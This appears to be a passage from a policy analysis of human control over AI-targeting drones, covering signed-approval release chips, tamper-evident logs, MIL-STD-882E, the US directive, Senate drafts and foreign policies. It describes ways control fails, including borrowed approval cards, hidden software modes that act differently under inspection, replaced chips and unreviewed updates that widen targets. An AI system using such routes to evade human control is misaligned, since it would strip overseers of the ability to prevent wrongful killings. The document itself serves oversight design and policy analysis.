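### Records that reveal tampering

The drone and the console both record every request, approval, refusal and change of mode, along with what the screen showed at the time. To make later editing visible, the recorder gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. The nth fingerprint is *hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*), where *eₙ* is the nth entry and *H* is the fingerprint function. Changing the fifth entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it.

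Someone with full control of the recorder could alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. The recorder sends its newest fingerprint to headquarters every few seconds so that an investigator can check whether the records still produce it. Investigators cannot detect the deletion of entries made after the last fingerprint arrived. When a drone loses its link, continues against an approved target and explodes, the explosion usually destroys the record of its final seconds, when the tracker might have switched to another object.

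Records help only if somebody reads them. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a proposal in the US House of Representatives for a programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents in the Defense Department. If Congress adopts it, mode changes that happened without an order and hurt nobody would be obvious incidents to report, because accident investigations rarely cover them.

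### Updates that cannot add a mode

The release chip stores the list of modes and the firing rules in read-only memory, so changing them requires replacing the chip. An update could still program the flight computer to attack after ten seconds of silence from the operator, but the chip would hold no signed approval, so the circuit would stay open.

Updates to the recognition software are harder to control. The drone installs an update only if both the manufacturer and the independent test authority have signed it. Before signing, the testers run perhaps 10,000 recorded road scenes through the old and new versions and examine every scene in which the proposals differ. If the new version proposes trucks in 40 scenes where the old one proposed nothing, the testers can see that the target profile has widened, even if the manufacturer described the update as a bug fix. They will miss changes that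 appear only in kinds of scenes they have no recordings of. Installing an approved update on five drones before the other 495 would limit the harm from any changes they missed.

A drone's behaviour can also change without an update. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists shifts in response to new inputs and declining performance over time among the problems that older rules for autonomous weapons did not account for. The worked design prevents the software from learning in flight, but a recogniser trained in summer may still do badly in snow. The test authority's signature should therefore expire, perhaps after six months, so that somebody has to test the software again.

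### The five routes through the design

| Route | What the design blocks | What it only records | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate change | A switch to veto mode by one person | A switch that two officers approve unwisely | A switch by one person who holds both keys |
| Lost link | Any new choice of target | The loss of the link | The tracker sliding to another object during an approved attack |
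| Side effect of a command | A change of mode, because "protect convoy" carries no signed permission for one | The command and the drone's new position | A change in which targets the drone finds and proposes |
| Update | A new mode or firing rule | A new version of the recognition software | Changes in recognition that the tests miss |
| Hollowing out | Nothing | Viewing times and refusals | Approval by habit |

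The design protects human control of weapon release more reliably than human control of target selection. A simple chip can check whether someone has signed an approval, because the answer is either yes or no. Selection includes searching for, recognising and ranking targets, and the targeting software does much of this even when every safeguard works.

### How the American standard prices a move from human to software

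MIL-STD-882E sorts software into categories by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. An engineer combines the category with the severity of the possible accident to find how much checking the software needs. The Department of Defense uses this method because past data cannot give a failure rate for software as it can for hardware. The last two columns of the table below apply to the most severe class of accident, which includes deaths. The drone examples are not from the standard.

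| Category | What the software does | Example on the drone | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of intervention in time | Veto mode with a countdown too short to use | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that needs immediate action | Veto mode with a workable countdown | 1 | The same as for category 1 |
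| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | Approval mode with the release chip | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Suggesting which road to search | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests |
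| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | Counting flying hours for the accounts office | 5 | None |

Changing the release from approval mode to veto mode moves the software from category 3 to category 2 and adds an analysis of the code to the required work. Making the countdown too short for anyone to veto the release moves the software to category 1 but adds no further work, because software that could kill already needs the fullest checks in category 2. For the next most severe class of accident, the index becomes stricter at both steps, going from 3 to 2 and then to 1.

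Analysing the code is useful for the release chip, whose program might be a few hundred lines long. It is much less useful for a neural network, because what the network recognises depends on millions of numbers set during training. The extra work that the standard requires for veto mode is therefore least useful for the neural network, even though that component gains the most control in that mode.

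Approval mode may not qualify for category 3 either. Software that informs critical decisions qualifies only if it has several independent backups, and an operator who sees only the software's picture of the tank does not have them. For that category, the standard also requires a "control entity" to complete the command but does not specify a person, so a manufacturer might argue that a second program is enough.

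The standard does not forbid any of these moves. If a project skips the required work for index 1, its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. In a presentation to defence engineers titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Smith (2012) describes the process as starting with an identified hazard. If nobody lists "a convoy command turns on veto mode" as a hazard, the table does not apply to it.

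The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a version of MIL-STD-882E with a first set of changes, appears to be the current edition. DeLuca and Vega (2024) write in *MIL-STD-882E* that the changes carried out part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. A working group had since found 62 gaps in the standard, and a new edition, 882F, was one option. An Air Force supplement (2026) still used the changed 882E in May 2026.

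### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2007 the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of Georgia Tech, proposed another kind of software check, which reviews a robot's decision to attack before the robot can fire. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions based on the law of war and obligations based on the mission's orders. It permits the attack only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. It then looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within limits.

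Arkin let the operator override the governor in either direction:

| Governor's verdict | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon does not fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon fires |
| Fire | No | The weapon fires |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon does not fire |

The third row makes this a veto mode, since the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. The table also shows why putting the override on a single button is dangerous. If an operator presses it to stop an attack that they believe the governor has permitted, but the governor has refused, the weapon fires. Arkin wanted operators to take explicit responsibility for overruling a refusal, which would help if the console showed which kind of override was about to happen. Separate controls would be safer, with a stop button that always stops the attack. In the worked design, a governor could block an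 attack that a person had approved but could never start one.

Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulated drone missions. The tests showed that a computer can apply such rules when it has the relevant facts, but not that a camera and a recognition program can supply those facts, such as whether the people in a courtyard are soldiers.

### Two recent proposals

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, focus on the company that supplies the AI. They start from the dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and refused to let the military use them without restrictions. Wei and Shu define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over the decisions that AI supports, including control over which version of a model it runs, what the model refuses to do, what goes into the records and who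 approves an action. A supplier with no military authority might change the advice that officers receive by updating its model overnight.

They argue that a human "in the loop" is too thin a safeguard, and that a system preserves human authority only if it has four properties:

- *Contestability*: authorised people can reject or override the model's output without breaking the rest of the process.
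- *Traceability*: they can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output.
- *Escalation*: ambiguous or serious cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- *Non-self-execution*: the model's output cannot directly trigger the use of force.

The release chip would provide non-self-execution, which amounts to a human-only function. The worked design covers contestability and part of traceability but has no escalation, so an unclear image goes to the same operator as a clear one. Escalation would be fairly easy to add in approval mode, because no attack happens while a second opinion is pending.

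Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental. They keep the details of their architecture secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether it would work. Sovereignty protects human control only if the state wants humans to keep control, because a government that sets the rules about what a model refuses can also loosen them.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method for finding weak points before a system is built. Analysts draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, mark every point where information passes between them, and apply a general list of possible failures to each point. They then adapt those failures to the system and trace the causes and effects of each through the diagram. The list includes people using the output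 in ways the designer did not intend, and machine faults such as instability, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output.

For the drone, one such point is the box that the software draws around a proposed tank. If the box is unstable, it may jump to a nearby truck just as the operator presses "fire", and the signed approval could then name the truck. Designers could require the box to stay on one object for two seconds before the button works, and include the image the operator saw in the signed message.

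Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented air traffic control system in which AI recommends changes to the landing order. They did not test whether the method helps analysts find more faults than older methods do.

### The claim that cloud models stay out of autonomous weapons

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the models will run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as drones. It argues that the models therefore could not power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device itself.

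The claim is plausible for a small drone facing jammers, because a large model in a distant data centre cannot guide it once the link fails, and even a working link adds delay. But a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without a person stepping in, wherever the computer is. A sentry gun cabled to a data centre, or a drone with a good link, could send its video to a cloud model and receive an order to fire with nobody involved.

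Anthropic had reportedly rejected the same idea when a cloud-only proposal came up in its own talks with the Pentagon. Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall*, relying on *The Atlantic*'s source, says the company considered the boundary between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks can connect drones on the battlefield to data centres.

A cloud model can also do much of the selecting before the drone takes over. Transformer quotes a report in *The Verge* that most of the decisions leading to a strike involve running powerful algorithms in the cloud first. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker calls the trigger the least AI-like part of an AI weapon. If a cloud model reduces 500 vehicles to a list of ten and a simple program on the drone attacks whichever it finds first, the model has done most of the narrowing without controlling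 the weapon.

An AI model can affect who controls a weapon even when its role is limited. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), people familiar with one project said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones, and would not handle targeting. But if a model translated "cover the convoy" into a command that also permitted firing, control would pass to software as a side effect. A release chip that required a signed permission would block this, whether the translation happened in the cloud or on the drone.

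As well as relying on location, OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, involves its own cleared staff, and says it can independently verify compliance, partly with classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. The source quoted in *The Verge* objected that a classifier could not confirm that a human had reviewed a decision to attack. That seems right unless the classifier has access to something like a signed approval. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from records obtained in a lawsuit, that the military wanted "minimal refusal rates". This does not show what OpenAI delivered.

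The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the protection depends on what those rules require. It also doesn't restrict other models. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) notes military interest in OpenAI models that customers can run offline, and CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains that engineers can compress smaller models to fit processors such as Nvidia's Jetson, the family found in the Molniya drones. Keeping one large model in the cloud may prevent its use in a jammed drone, but it does little to prevent other AI from being used to choose targets.

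### Captured drones, altered software, borrowed cards and habit

In the worked design, an enemy who captures a drone gets only public keys, which cannot sign approvals for other drones. The enemy can still replace the release chip and use that drone under any rules they like. Losing a console with the operator's card in it is worse, because the console can send genuine approvals until headquarters cancels its key. A drone that is already flying and being jammed might not receive the cancellation.

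A unit's own technicians could replace the chip too. To detect this, the ground station could send the chip a random number before launch, to be signed with a secret key built into the original. A substitute without that key could not produce the signature. The manufacturer could still make a chip that passes this check but has different rules, so the check protects the army from its technicians better than it protects anyone from the manufacturer or the army.

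Borrowed cards are probably more common than forged signatures. During a bombardment, the duty officer might leave a card and its code with the commander to save time. The commander could then switch the drone to veto mode alone, and the records would show that two people had agreed. The fingerprints would protect this false entry as well as they protect true ones, and investigators might trust it more than they would a handwritten log. Officers will have less reason to share cards if a proper approval takes five seconds instead of a minute.

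Habit is the hardest of these problems to detect because the operator breaks no rule. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, but an operator who never refuses may just have good software. Suppose that 2% of the software's proposals are wrong and that an attentive operator catches every one. That operator would still have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding nothing to refuse in 100 proposals. Over 300 proposals, the chance falls to about 0.2%, so a supervisor would have good reason to worry about an operator who had refused none. By then, an inattentive operator would on average have approved six wrong targets.

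Planting false targets in exercises would show sooner whether operators are still checking the system's proposals. If one proposal in ten is a deliberate mistake, an operator who approves 50 in a row has almost certainly stopped checking. Planting false targets in combat could kill someone, so supervisors would have to infer crews' behavior under fire from their behavior in training.

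## What rules and weapons reviews require

Few rules address whether a drone may have a switch between approval mode and veto mode. Most official texts cover how much human judgement a weapon must allow, but not who may change that amount during an operation.

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed text. It governs how the American military designs, tests, buys and uses such weapons. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would put much of it into law. France and Britain have their own policies, and the UN group in Geneva has been drafting an international text. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires countries that have joined it to review new weapons under Article 36.

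| Text | Must a human perform the critical functions? | Who may change the mode? | Must the change be visible? | What must happen when the link fails? | Does a new mode or update need a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | No | Trained operators, within what senior officials approved | The display must show the system's status | No specific rule | Yes, if it makes the weapon autonomous or takes it well outside an earlier approval |
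| US Senate draft, 2026 | Only for nuclear launch | No rule on leaving manual control, but there must be a way back | Operators must receive monitoring data | No specific rule in published accounts | New operating states need tests, in the bill it largely follows |
| French distinction | No, within limits that commanders set | People, not the weapon | Not covered | Not covered | Through Article 36 |
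| British policy, 2022 | No, but human involvement must suit the context | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Through Article 36 |
| UN drafts | No, but human judgement and control must suit the context | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Article 36 | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, if the result is a "new" weapon, which it does not define |

### How the American directive treats a weapon with two modes

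The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, thinks judgement before launch can be enough, and the wording allows that reading.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of one model. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further operator input once somebody activates it. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. The hypothetical drone is therefore semi-autonomous in approval mode and autonomous in veto mode.

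A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes must pass the stricter procedure, called senior review. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so a promise to keep the drone in approval mode would not exempt it. The review requirement thus depends partly on what a weapon's switch makes possible, which is close to Enemark's view.

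The word "intended" leaves some room for argument. DevDroid's guns have no automatic firing option, but the company says it could enable one. Someone could argue that such a gun has no autonomous mode until then. The update that enabled it would then turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, which also requires senior review. The rule works as long as somebody accurately describes the update to the people who decide whether it needs review.

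Some defensive weapons are exempt even though they fire by themselves. An operator must supervise them, they must target equipment rather than people, and they must be used to stop sudden or overwhelming attacks on bases or crewed platforms, or to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Phalanx fits this description. Because the exemption depends on intended use, a drone might qualify while defending a convoy from incoming drones but lose the exemption when it flies ahead to attack tanks. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside these limits without senior approval. This is the directive's clearest limit on switching authority, but it depends on people obeying orders, because the weapon will operate the same way whether or not they do.

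For a weapon that has passed review, the directive requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The display must give feedback on the system's status and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. A console that showed only the name of the mode would probably not meet this requirement, so the directive addresses the kind of misunderstanding that led to the deaths at Nagoya. But it does not require a second person to approve a switch to veto mode, or require the mode to expire. It requires technology that relevant staff can audit, but does not specify that the weapon must record each change of mode.

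### Testing the transitions between states

The directive's most precise language about switching is in its rules on testing. An operating state is the system's status at a given moment, and a "state transition matrix" lists which states the system can move to from each state.

The Patriot's two operating modes and two launcher settings made four states, with twelve possible moves between them. Testers who went through all twelve moves should have found the one that, in Hawley's account, led the system to fire at the F/A-18. They might have missed it if they had checked only that each state worked properly. A third operating mode would make six states and thirty moves.

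After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires further testing of software changes, partly to identify new operating states. A change to the matrix "may require" another operational test of the whole system. This rule would cover an update that added no new mode but switched the drone from approval to veto whenever its link failed. But the director of operational test and evaluation decides whether to order the extra tests. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

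### The lost-link clause that disappeared

The 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. For example, a drone that lost its link could finish attacking a tank the operator had chosen, but could not select and attack another.

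The 2023 version has no such clause. According to Breaking Defense, the rewrite expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new limits on development. Like the 2012 version, it treats degraded communications and jamming as possible causes of failure. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must stop or obtain more input from the operator. A jammed drone cannot obtain input, so it would have to stop. But if the commander intended it to keep hunting for targets after losing contact, continuing would be consistent with the rule.

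The deletion may matter less than it appears to. The old clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons, and under the current rules a drone designed to start selecting targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so it must go through senior review. The practical loss is clarity, because engineers now have to work out from several definitions what the drone must do, which the 2012 text stated in one sentence.

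### Waivers, and an update that is overdue

In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The requirement for appropriate human judgement still applies, but senior officials then don't have to check in advance that the design meets it.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it will probably last. The waiver does not need Congress's approval, and the military may already have used the weapon by the time the notice arrives. The requirement does not apply when officials decide that a weapon falls under one of the exemptions, because there is then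 no waiver to report. The act also expands existing reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, so members of Congress may know more than the public does.

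An unpublished revision would be consistent with how the Pentagon handled its targeting doctrine. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says officials approved a new edition in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For firing, that would be a move from approval mode towards veto mode. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be true alongside the doctrine, because the doctrine's chapter concerns the future, but it is little guide to what a later commander may do.

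It is also unclear how the update should define an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for revising the existing definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. That would help with silent transfers, because a change of mode might happen in software at headquarters without any change to the drones in the field.

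### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules in its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027. The Arms Control Association lists the main requirements. Human operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop it. Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control. The military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

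These rules do more than the directive to help humans take back control, but they do little to make it harder to hand control to the AI. A drone with a one-press switch to veto mode could comply if it also had a one-press switch to manual. If a drone lost its link, the fail-safe would help only if the drone also stopped attacking. The repository could at least collect reports of harmless mode errors that accident investigations miss.

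The draft would bar the military from using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the one decision it reserves for people without exception. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft does not. Because the draft restricts how AI is used and not how weapons are designed, it would not by itself require a physical barrier that keeps software from completing a launch.

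Much of the committee's language follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The details of that bill show how the review process might work, although the committee may have changed them:

- One under secretary would verify a weapon before prototyping and again before fielding, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs the second time. The directive requires three officials to approve at each stage.
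- A verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". A drone with weekly software updates would go through about 156 versions in that time.
- New operating states would need tests, as under the directive, and the same director would decide when.
- The military could use a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the secretary found it safer and more reliable for the purpose than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exception within 30 days.

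The last provision resembles Heller's argument that machines may eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. It makes unsupervised operation depend on a comparison with supervised weapons, which is sensible if the comparison is fair. It would also give Congress a say before the weapon is used, whereas Congress is notified of a waiver only afterwards.

None of this was law in early December 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. The House version separately calls for updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons. On 14 July, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the Senate bill failed by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Such motions normally need 60. In mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass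 a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

If the bill dies with this Congress in January, its supporters will have to start again, but from a stronger position. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together, and wants the command to begin operating by October 2027. The secretary can delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not act, according to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command may therefore be using these weapons before Congress settles the rules for them.

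### The French and British positions

France has said it will not develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it may develop or use partially autonomous ones. Its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, set out the distinction in a 2021 opinion. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules beyond the framework people had set, and could act without any commander assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify and attack targets within limits of time, place and circumstance that commanders have set.

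Under this definition, a drone in veto mode could count as partially autonomous even though software performs both critical functions. Under France's line, commanders may hand a critical function to the software, but the software may not extend its own role. This would rule out a drone that learned in flight to attack a new kind of vehicle. How the line applies to adaptive automation is less clear. If commanders approve a rule that puts the drone in veto mode whenever its operator falls behind, each switch follows a rule that people chose. The same reasoning could permit a default that continues the attack when the communications link is lost.

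Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A British designer could therefore satisfy the policy with approval mode in one situation and pre-set limits in another, and the published statement contains no rule for switching between them.

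Britain may be reconsidering how much it leaves to people. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, mentions in one line that the *Financial Times* had learned that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This is weak evidence of what ministers are considering, because it is second-hand and gives no details. The 2022 policy already allows control through pre-set limits, so a change might widen the use of that option rather than introduce a new principle.

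### The talks in Geneva

In the UN group's 2023 report, states agreed by consensus that they should limit the kinds of target a weapon can attack, as well as the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are useful for a drone in veto mode, but the report did not settle who may change them after launch. Later drafts added that human judgement and control should suit the context, a standard much like Britain's.

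Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference didn't decide this either. The group will recommend a legal status as part of its two-year mandate, and could still recommend a binding protocol. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts all others.

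Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. This favours wording that each government can interpret in its own way. A rule that two people must approve any switch to veto mode would be easier to check than a rule requiring suitable human judgement, but a state whose military lets one person make the switch would have a concrete reason to block it.

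### Does a new mode make a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer would ask, for example, whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians in the conditions where the military expects to use it. The state conducts its own review and does not have to publish it. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the American military carries out legal reviews under its own rules.

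The treaty does not define "new". A 2006 ICRC guide interprets the duty as covering existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. The American directive explicitly calls for legal review of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of weapons with autonomous functions.

A software change should prompt another review if it undermines an assumption behind the earlier one. Suppose lawyers approved the hypothetical drone because an operator would look at every target and refuse to attack an ambulance. An update that adds veto mode removes the basis for that approval, since the drone will now fire if the operator does nothing. The airframe and warhead are the same, but the lawyers need new evidence about how well the software recognises ambulances. In that sense, the update creates a new weapon, or at least a new method of using the old one.

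| Change to the drone | What the earlier review assumed | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer label on the "fire" button | Nothing that has changed | No |
| Veto mode added to a drone that had only approval mode | A person would accept or refuse each target | Yes |
| Veto mode unlocked after lawyers had reviewed it | The mode would operate as tested | No, if the software and the conditions are the same |
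| Target profile widened from tanks to trucks | The software would propose only tanks | Yes |
| Lost-link default changed from flying home to hunting | No attack without contact | Yes |

The directive's test for another senior review is narrower than this. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, but the list doesn't include loss of supervision. An update that shortened the veto period from twenty seconds to two would leave the operator no real chance to intervene, yet it might change only one number in the code, and officials could plausibly call the difference insubstantial.

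Reviewers are also under pressure to work quickly and rely on earlier approvals. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons under which legal reviews should take no more than about ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The department's announcement, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that this limit applies only when the configuration is also the same. This limit is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate work, provided that officials treat a new control mode as a new configuration.

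Some evidence suggests that monitoring after deployment is patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent more than 300 projects. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before a weapon enters service, and a review of an update can begin only if somebody notices that the weapon's behaviour has changed. The office that helps staff follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions.

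### What an inspector could check

An inspector with access to a drone could start by tracing the wires from the arming circuit, looking for an antenna and identifying the processor. If the drone has a release chip like the one in the worked design, the test suggested for the ATLAS trigger would show whether the flight computer can arm the warhead by itself, without anyone having to understand the targeting program.

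Checking the modes takes more work. The inspector would need the manufacturer's list of operating states and would try each transition, including those that follow a lost link, a restart or a low battery. To check that a drone still runs the software that passed these tests, the inspector could calculate a digital fingerprint of the installed program and compare it with the one on file. The inspector should read the memory directly, because an altered drone could be programmed to report the correct fingerprint.

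Inspecting a few drones from a large fleet may give false assurance. If ten drones out of 500 contain altered software, an inspector who examines 30 at random has about a 46% chance of finding at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% would require checking about 130 drones. Because software can be changed quickly, the result would be reliable only while the drones remained sealed or under guard.

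A hidden software mode is harder to find. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A drone could behave as a human-controlled weapon until it received a code or crossed a particular line on the map. Reading the source code might reveal such a mode, but few governments would show a modern weapon's code to a foreign inspector, who might learn how to defeat the weapon. Foreign inspection is therefore more promising for physical barriers than for software modes, though the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectorate for either.

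### Certifying a weapon before anyone buys it

Governments can inspect weapons before buying them, even without a treaty. Before signing a contract, a buyer can insist on seeing the code, ask the maker to remove a mode, and refuse to buy if the maker declines. The buyer has less leverage after signing, when it may depend on the maker for spare parts and updates. Customers reportedly requested safeguards for the Super aEgis II, which sets a modest precedent for such demands.

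A useful certificate would apply to one configuration. It would list the control modes, the permitted transitions between them and who can order each one, what the weapon does when its link fails, and the software's fingerprint. If an update changed the fingerprint, the certificate would lapse until the certifier had examined the difference. That would catch changes the maker thought too small to mention and prevent three years of updates from accumulating under one approval.

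The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer's description of its own product. The American regulator certified the aircraft, but important officials there did not know that Boeing had greatly increased, during development, how far the MCAS flight-control software could move the stabiliser. A weapons certifier would need its own engineers and the power to test the finished product. It should also be independent of the officials who want the weapon in service, which is difficult when the same defence ministry employs everyone involved.

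Cost is the most serious objection to certifying small drones. Suppose certification costs $500,000, an invented figure, and each drone costs $100. Certification would add $50 to the price of each drone in a run of 10,000, but only $2.50 in a run of 200,000. It would therefore suit a standard model that an army buys in bulk much better than the designs of a small workshop that changes its drones every few weeks in response to enemy jamming. An army could reduce the burden by certifying the release chip once and requiring every workshop to use it. The workshops could then change their navigation and tracking software freely, but the certificate would guarantee only that a person had approved the release, not that the drone had found the right target.
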